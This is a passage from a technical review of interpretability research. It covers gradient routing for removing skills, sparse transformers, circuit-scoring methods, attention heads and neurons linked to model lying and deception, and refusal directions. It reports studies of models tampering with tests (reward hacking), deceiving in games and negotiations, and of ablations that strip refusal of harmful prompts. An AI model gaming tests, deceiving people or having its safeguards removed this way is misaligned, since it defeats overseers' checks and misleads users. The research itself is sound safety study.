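The mixed neuron is therefore cheaper when *b*² < *b*₁² + *b*₂². The pure neurons each need an offset of 1, so the right-hand side is 2. If both variables are sometimes −1 at the same moment, their sum falls to −2, the mixed neuron needs an offset of 2, and *b*² is 4. Pure neurons are then cheaper. But if one variable is never very low when the other is, the sum might never fall below −1. The mixed neuron then needs an offset of only 1, and mixing is cheaper. (One mixed neuron cannot convey both variables, so this comparison concerns one neuron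 in a population that encodes them together.)

According to Dorrell and colleagues, Whittington and colleagues showed in 2023 that statistically independent variables lead to pure neurons in this kind of model. Dorrell and colleagues prove that neurons also specialise when the variables are correlated, as long as every combination of extreme values occurs. If some extreme combinations never occur, the best code may mix the variables. In one simulated dataset, removing a single data point changed the best code from pure to mixed.

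The proof covers linear networks, but experiments with nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. In one, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When the two answers varied independently, each hidden unit specialised in one or the other. Removing the extreme combinations of answers from the training data made many units encode both. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, and correlations that left the extremes in place had less effect. Without the energy penalties and the requirement that activity be nonnegative, the units did not specialise even when the answers were independent.

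The theory applies only loosely to language models. Dorrell and colleagues point out that common training methods penalise large weights and that ReLU units are never negative, both of which resemble the theory's assumptions. But the proof also assumes more neurons than variables, which is not the case in superposition, and the residual stream can take negative values. Even so, the theory gives auditors a reason to check whether the training data ever separated two properties that a component seems to confuse.

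### Gradient routing

Researchers can choose in advance where a network will learn something, instead of waiting for modules to form. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the error on an example, and then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the example change a part of the network as usual, and a mask of 0 prevents it.

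To remove a skill, they use three steps:

1. They add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. During training, they let examples of the unwanted skill change the extra neurons but limit or reverse the changes these examples make to the original ones in those layers. All neurons still take part in the model's predictions.
3. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly retrain the model on other text to repair the damage.

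One experiment used gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to remove its skill at stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the skill than leaving the labelled stories out of training. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

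Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned something useful for forest stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", and adding a number to it steered the model towards writing about California.

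In a larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They then deleted those neurons, retrained the model on general text for 32 steps, and tried to restore the lost knowledge using two examples of hazardous biology. Loss is the model's prediction error, so a larger increase means more damage.

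| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the neurons at first hurt performance on general text slightly more than on biology, so an immediate ablation test did not show that they were specific to virology. The difference appeared only after retraining, which restored the model's general ability but not all of its ability in biology. An auditor who looked only at the results from before retraining would have concluded that routing had failed.

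### Selective gradient masking

A later version reduces the collateral damage. In selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. They then treat three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters, because the researchers set all other gradients to zero.
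- Text labelled as acceptable passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text passes through the whole model and can change any parameter.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. In one experiment, they removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In another, they removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For biology, they had reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

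The Spanish experiment measured how much unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the model. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its knowledge of Spanish was about that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 such tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Gradients from unlabelled Spanish text fell mainly on the reserved parameters, which supports the absorption explanation.

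In the Wikipedia model, selective masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, and even more than a stricter filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those related fields than the stricter filter did. General knowledge fell by as much as it would with about 5 to 6% less training compute. The masked model and the strictly filtered model both took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, while a model whose biology knowledge had been removed after training by a standard method took 50. The masked model's slow relearning is good evidence that the knowledge had been in the deleted parameters and that deletion had not merely blocked its use.

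### Tests on larger models

Results from 2026 extend routing to models with billions of parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module but only sometimes trained the shared part of the model. The researchers could then switch off any combination of modules.

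From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the modular models closely matched models trained on data with the removed subjects filtered out, in what they lost and in what they kept. As models grew, removal had a larger effect relative to ordinary training, and the lost subjects became harder to restore. Switching on several modules together did not weaken any of them. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the modular model with a module switched off was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training compute. The filtered model was as good at them as an ordinary model given 85%.

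The 60% also shows how much of a subject a model can handle without that subject's module, because general language skills help to predict any text. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially. They ran the two largest sizes only once each and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

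Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing during reinforcement learning to isolate reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. A model with 8 billion parameters had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but it could also pass by tampering with the test. The researchers froze the model and added two equal sets of neurons, one of them removable. When a monitor detected tampering, only the removable set learned from the attempt. Other attempts trained both sets, and the model also practised a separate coding task with the removable set switched off.

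With both sets active, the trained model replaced the test with a trivial one in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable set reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero, and when cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In a control without routing, deleting the same set left a hacking rate of about 22%, so adding a removable set was not enough to concentrate the hacking there.

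Ward and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model with 32 billion parameters that learned from recorded attempts at coding tasks. When they prompted the model to cheat, the version without routing did so on about 80% of tasks, while the routed version never did. However, they trained only one model per method, and the advantage was less clear without the prompt. They also note that routing could fail if useful skills develop in the removable neurons and disappear with them, or if what those neurons learn from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

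### Transformers with few connections

Routing separates the skills that researchers label, but most of the network remains as hard to read as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole network easier to divide by removing most of its connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

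They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every component outside it at that component's average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

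The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has positive activity for double marks and negative activity for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit's four main components together have 41 connections, so most of them lead outside the circuit. Some, but not all, of the circuit's parts kept the same meaning across the wider training data.

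Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

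For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models predict text less well, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Barez and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult. The separation is also incomplete. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also did other jobs. Examining single connections may help. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

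Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an existing model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception. In early tests of such imitation, which involved quotation marks and line endings in code, they changed one feature in a sparse model and translated the change into the activations of an ordinary model, whose predictions shifted as expected.

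### Expectations for refusal and deception

None of these experiments measured refusal or deception, so applying their results to either is inference. Developers usually train refusal late, when a model can already recognise dangerous subjects and write a polite apology. Driscoll and colleagues' networks learned a late task through one new input because they already had the operations it required. If refusal training works similarly, it would mostly add a signal that directs existing abilities towards refusing. An auditor might then find a few components, or a single direction, that can switch refusal on. The components that recognise harm and write the reply would also serve many other purposes.

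There is little reason to expect late training to produce a separate refusal module unless developers impose one. Yang and colleagues' networks shared more units between tasks when they learned new tasks while protecting old ones, and without routing, reward hacking was not confined to a spare set of neurons. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues also gives little reason to expect separation, because harmful requests and refusals mostly occur together in training. Examples that separate them, such as those where the model refuses a harmless request because it lacks a tool, might encourage more distinct representations.

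Deception seems even less likely to have its own module. To mislead someone, a model has to keep track of what is true, predict what the other person will believe and write something plausible. It also needs these skills to teach, negotiate or write fiction, so ordinary training would develop them anyway. Cloud and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, which draw on much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology, and they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it. There could still be a small, specific signal that directs a model's general skills towards deception. If an ablation stopped a model from misleading people but left it just as good at predicting what a misinformed person will do, that would be evidence for such a signal.

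## Tracing and ablation experiments, from grammar to lying

Researchers have to trace and ablate a trained language model's components to find out whether it has a specific signal for deception. They developed these methods largely on simpler behaviours such as grammar, where the right answer is clear and test sentences are easy to write. The results for grammar are strong, at least for the sentences tested. The evidence on lying is more limited, and studies of ablation have found several ways it can produce misleading results.

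### Finding and scoring a circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The researcher writes pairs of sentence openings that differ only in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb. The usual measure is the gap between the model's logits for "are" and "is". (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.)

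The next step is to rank the components by their contribution to this gap. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's contribution as

(its activation on the original sentence − its activation on the altered one) × (the change in the gap per unit of its activation).

A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two sentences and the gap is sensitive to the neuron's activation. The highest-scoring neurons form the candidate circuit, *C*.

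The researcher then measures the average gap under four conditions. Let *m*(*M*) be the gap in the intact model and *m*(∅) the gap when every candidate component is held at its average activation. Let *m*(*C*) be the gap when only the circuit works normally, and *m*(not *C*) the gap when only the circuit is ablated. The two standard scores are

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

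completeness = [*m*(not *C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model does not. (Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.) The invented examples below show why researchers need both scores. The intact model has a gap of 4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.

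| Candidate circuit | Gap with only the circuit working | Gap with only the circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly perfect circuit | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One of two routes that can each do the whole job | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One link in a longer chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because both scores use averages, a circuit that is too strong on some sentences and too weak on others can still have a faithfulness of 1. Neither score measures performance on other tasks, so a circuit with perfect scores may not be specific to the behaviour.

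### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied these scores to Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They used four sentence patterns, some of which put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, they selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

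About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Each neuron was counted separately at each position in a sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Only MLP neurons were candidates, so the attention heads worked normally throughout. These neurons are therefore sufficient only in combination with the heads.

The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from the latents of sparse autoencoders. This was surprising because researchers had generally believed that neurons were too hard to interpret to be useful units for circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP block's output, each of which combines all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that features tend to line up with neurons because each neuron applies its nonlinear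 function separately, whereas no such function is applied to each entry of the output. A better way of estimating the neurons' contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

Many of the neurons had labels that fit the task. One responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another had positive activations at the end of joined names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative ones on plural forms in languages other than English.

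The same method worked on a question that takes two steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 of them into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions tested, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

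These experiments don't show whether the 200 grammar neurons also serve other tasks. The scores would be the same even if ablating those neurons also ruined the model's arithmetic. Some neurons do recur across tasks. When tracing circuits for the capitals question and similar tasks, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared at many positions in the circuits for every dataset. Excluding them makes the remaining circuit easier to read but makes the computation look more task-specific than it is.

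In Li and Subramani's comparison of six tasks, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, which gives some reason to expect specificity. But grammar is a difficult case because almost every English sentence has a verb that must agree with its subject, so neurons that did nothing but grammar could still be necessary for many other tasks.

### The attention heads behind instructed lying

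Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the components that a model uses when told to lie. They prompted the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with requests such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" They defined the probability of lying as 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. Without the instruction to lie, the same calculation gave the model's ordinary error rate.

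Much of the relevant computation took place before the answer began. The chat format puts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. The researchers passed activations from intermediate layers through the model's final output step to see which word each layer would predict. At the marker tokens, some layers already predicted false answers such as "Sydney". The model also formed answers early when it was telling the truth, so forming an answer early is not itself a sign of lying.

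Ablation gave stronger evidence. Huan and colleagues zeroed the output of MLP blocks at the marker tokens, five layers at a time. Doing this in layers 1 to 15 greatly reduced lying and often made the model tell the truth. The same ablations had much less effect when the model was answering truthfully.

The researchers also traced how information moved by blocking attention between particular tokens. The marker tokens received the subject of the question, such as "Australia", at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer then used the result at around layer 13. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

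The model has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test every combination. The researchers first found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal along with the first reduced it most, and so on. They used questions that the model normally got wrong less than 10% of the time but got wrong more than 90% of the time when told to lie. After they set 12 heads to zero, lying fell to about the model's normal error rate.

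The evidence that this transfers to longer conversations is slight. Huan and colleagues give one example, in which the prompt asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos. The intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it described the founder of Amazon.

The researchers checked the model's other abilities under a different intervention, steering it towards honesty. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 61.3% to between 59.4% and 59.7%. All the heads were intact in that test, so it does not show what else the 12 heads do.

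The heads might only pass on the instruction to lie. If ablation stops the word "lie" from influencing the answer, the model will respond as if nobody had asked it to lie. Researchers could test this by ablating the same heads while asking the model to answer in French, or to name a country's second-largest city. If the model failed to follow those instructions too, the heads would not be specific to lying. Instructed lying is also an unusual kind of deception, because the person who receives the false answer asked for it.

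### Deception without an instruction

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied models that had a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one setting, the model played a card game in which it could misstate its cards. In others, it sold a used car with known defects, or negotiated a salary and could invent a better offer. A program with access to the true state of affairs labelled each outcome.

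The four models in the study write out their reasoning before they act. To find where a model became likely to deceive, the researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended in deception. A single sentence sometimes raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

They then paired each such sentence with an honest alternative that followed the same reasoning, and patched some heads by copying their activations from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. They used only the card game to choose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3% of the total. In the other four settings, patching the same heads reduced this probability by 31 to 77%. Patching random sets of the same size typically reduced it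 by less than 15%, though by about 27% in one model.

This is better evidence for a general mechanism than the 12 heads are, because heads chosen in one setting worked in four others and the models had not been told to lie. But the main measure is the probability of a particular sentence, and a model could still deceive someone using different words. When the researchers steered the selected heads in one model while it wrote the next 50 tokens, the share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63% to 52%.

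Some of what the study counts as deception may be error, because when the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. The study's controls could also be closer. Copying activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had a smaller effect than copying them from the honest alternative, but a closer control would use another deceptive sentence that followed the same reasoning. The evidence for Quirke's supposed time-addition head looked convincing until a closely matched control had an equally large effect.

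### Deception that returned after retraining

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about removing deception. The experiment used the 82-million-parameter model DistilGPT-2 and a set of 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two of the model's layers and scored each latent by dividing its highest activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones. Each cycle removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring latents, then trained the model for five rounds on false statements alone.

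The deception score fell sharply after each ablation but recovered during the training that followed, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. Meanwhile the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

The behaviour's return after retraining does not show that the model had kept a second copy of it, because training on false statements teaches the behaviour again. A better test is to compare how quickly the ablated model learns the behaviour with how quickly a model that never had it does, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. Perplexity rose mainly during the retraining, and narrow training can harm general ability even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control in which random latents are removed.

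DistilGPT-2 is also too small to be a good subject for a study of deception. It probably knows too few facts for its false statements to count as lies, and the paper's score measures the activity of latents rather than the number of false answers. The latents may therefore have distinguished the two sets of statements by style. The experiment does show that removing latents gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model. It does not contradict the findings of Huan and colleagues, who did no retraining after ablating attention heads.

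### Compensation by other components

A model can also make up for an ablation immediately, without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 prompts about facts. The paper measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

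The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. Later layers were making up part of the loss:

total effect = direct effect − compensation.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. When ablated, a middle layer that added 2 to the logit would seem to contribute only about 0.6.

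Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer but lowered it less once the ablated layer stopped raising it. Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup heads in the smallest GPT-2 model in 2022 and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

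Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads, across several model families and on ordinary training text. Compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded what was lost. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. The model's final normalisation step rescales the residual stream, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, the step amplifies everything that remains. Small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output also cancel less of it when the head is gone.

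A step-by-step search like the one that found the 12 lying heads can miss heads that compensate for each other. If two heads can each perform the other's function, removing either one alone changes little, so the search may select neither.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps. A dose of 1 was the normal activation, −1 was the activation for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 was halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much other units, mostly individual neurons, supported the correct verdict.

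A backup that switches on only after damage should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 later units closely followed a straight line:

contribution = *b* + γ × dose,

where *b* and γ are fixed for each unit, apart from a small difference in *b* between true and false statements. For 52 of the units, γ was negative. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The unit contributes −1 at the normal dose, so it opposes the correct verdict in the intact model. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5. It looks like a backup that has come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

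The researchers fitted the lines to three doses and then tested them on two doses in between. The typical error was at most 9% of a unit's range. They note that another smooth curve might fit as well. They also chose units whose outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, and studied only one-word verdicts, so compensation may work differently elsewhere.

The dose scale also shows that setting a component to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for a matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. For the true statement, an activation of 0 is a dose of −4, well past the −1 that indicates a false statement. The ablation would then push the model towards judging the statement false instead of leaving it without information. Huan and colleagues set attention heads to zero, so some of the effect on lying might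 come from a similar push. Repeating the experiment with the heads held at a neutral value would help rule this out.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

Researchers often check that they have found the right location by changing something there and seeing if the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

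To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a method developed by Meng and colleagues. In one example, the prompt says that the Space Needle is in the city of, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns. The tracing effect is

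(probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise).

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If the model stores a fact in the layers with large tracing effects, editing should work best there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

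The relationship is weak partly because edits at every layer tested except the last achieved, on average, more than 96% of the largest possible improvement, which left little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

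A strong edit in one layer may override information the model has gathered in others, since all layers add to the same residual stream. So an auditor who makes a model honest by editing a component has found a way to control its lies, but not necessarily where it forms them. The same applies to interventions on refusal.

Tracing still shows which activations carry the information on a given prompt, but those activations are not necessarily the best place to intervene. A successful intervention also does not confirm that the trace was correct.

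### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a careful search may find only one of many circuits that fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that the mouse's warning neuron needed. The researchers ran each circuit in it separately, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

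The 85 circuits also had an average of 536 valid interpretations each. The researchers tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output could be read from the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Either label can fit the data, so a circuit with several such neurons can have many valid combinations of labels.

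The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They required that changing a step in the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Two different algorithms passed this test in the same network, and together they matched its neurons in 159 distinct ways. So even a perfect score in an intervention test did not identify a single algorithm or location.

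The number of possible explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the problem in one respect. A circuit passed if it reproduced the behaviour by itself, which tests faithfulness but not completeness. If a network contains two separate circuits that each compute XOR, ablating one leaves the other working, so neither is complete. Requiring completeness as well would exclude both, although their union might pass. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts of the network a circuit leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

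It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, where nobody can list every circuit. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so these two effects would work against each other. Researchers could at least repeat the search without the 12 lying heads and see whether another small set works just as well.

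## Experiments on refusal in neurons, directions and weights

Researchers have looked for refusal in directions, latents, neurons, attention heads and weights, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that one direction, or about a hundred neurons, can control refusal. Others find no part of the network that serves only safety. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed and measured different things.

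### One direction that controls refusal

Much of this work responds to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published in 2024. They computed a steering direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made a range of chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction was therefore necessary for many refusals and, in the looser sense, sufficient to produce them. These results don't show that it is the only such direction or that it has no other function.

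*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies that found more structure in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that several independent directions can control refusal, and Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Joad and colleagues also note that earlier work treated all safety violations as one class and left open whether the result extends to refusals unrelated to safety.

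### Eleven kinds of refusal

To find out, they sorted prompts into 11 categories. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Two others cover requests for something the model cannot do, such as transcribing audio, and requests that treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two more cover incomplete requests and requests with no determinable answer. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

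The researchers computed a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. They compared Gemma's directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for inability and missing information formed another.

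Different categories might have different directions just because their prompts are about different subjects. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that each kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal. They then computed new directions from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with them. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the stated reason as intended, but by only 4 to 7 responses, and two did not shift it at all. The test is therefore only modest evidence that the reason for a refusal affects the direction.

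The usual "refusal direction" may represent the harmfulness of a request at least as much as the act of refusing it. Researchers usually find this direction by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. If both comparisons mainly captured refusal, they should give similar directions, but the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10.

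### Adding a direction and removing it

The researchers steered each model with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly all prompts. Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

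The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma always cited its own limitations, even when the request was harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said in 76% of its refusals that the request was unclear. The effect on style was less consistent in Llama.

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for refusal. However, strong steering hides differences between them, because refusal cannot exceed 100%. At a moderate strength, the safety and over-refusal directions made Gemma refuse 96 to 100% of harmless prompts, while the four directions for inability and missing information made it refuse 47 to 71%.

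Removing directions had different effects. The table below compares the two interventions in Gemma for five of the directions. The last column gives the share of previously refused prompts, from all categories, that the model stopped refusing.

| Category used to compute the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding it | Refusals lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 97% | 0.4% |
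| Incomplete requests | 94% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 100% | 14% |
| General harmful requests | 100% | 2% |

Adding most of these directions can make Gemma refuse, but the model refuses almost as often without them. A researcher who had only steered the model might have called any of them "the refusal direction". Removing some single-category directions had larger effects in the other two models.

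The researchers infer that the categories share a common component, partly because they report that removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together eliminated 70 to 87% of refusals. But according to the paper's appendix, removing directions of this kind eliminated 27 to 46% on average, and the higher figures came from directions computed from other sets of prompts. The lower figures still suggest a shared component, but less strongly than the higher ones would.

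Joad and colleagues also removed one direction derived from safety prompts and tested each category separately. Gemma had originally refused every harmful prompt in this test. After the removal, its refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15% in the safety and over-refusal categories, and to between 34 and 45% in the four other categories. Across all three models, refusal rates in those four categories mostly stayed at about 30 to 50%, though the rate for incomplete requests fell to 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The surviving refusals, which Joad and colleagues emphasise, show that the model has other ways to refuse. However, Gemma also lost more than half of its non-safety refusals, so the direction is not specific to safety.

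### Many parts behind one control

A small model shows how different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose a network refuses whenever its activation *h* has a component greater than 0.4 along a shared direction *u*. Each of two categories of request also has its own direction, *s*₁ or *s*₂, which affects how the network words its refusal. All three directions are orthogonal unit vectors.

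A request in category 1 produces the activation *u* + *s*₁, a request in category 2 produces *u* + *s*₂, and a harmless request produces 0. Comparing refused and answered prompts, a researcher would find the unit directions

*r*₁ = (*u* + *s*₁)/√2 and *r*₂ = (*u* + *s*₂)/√2.

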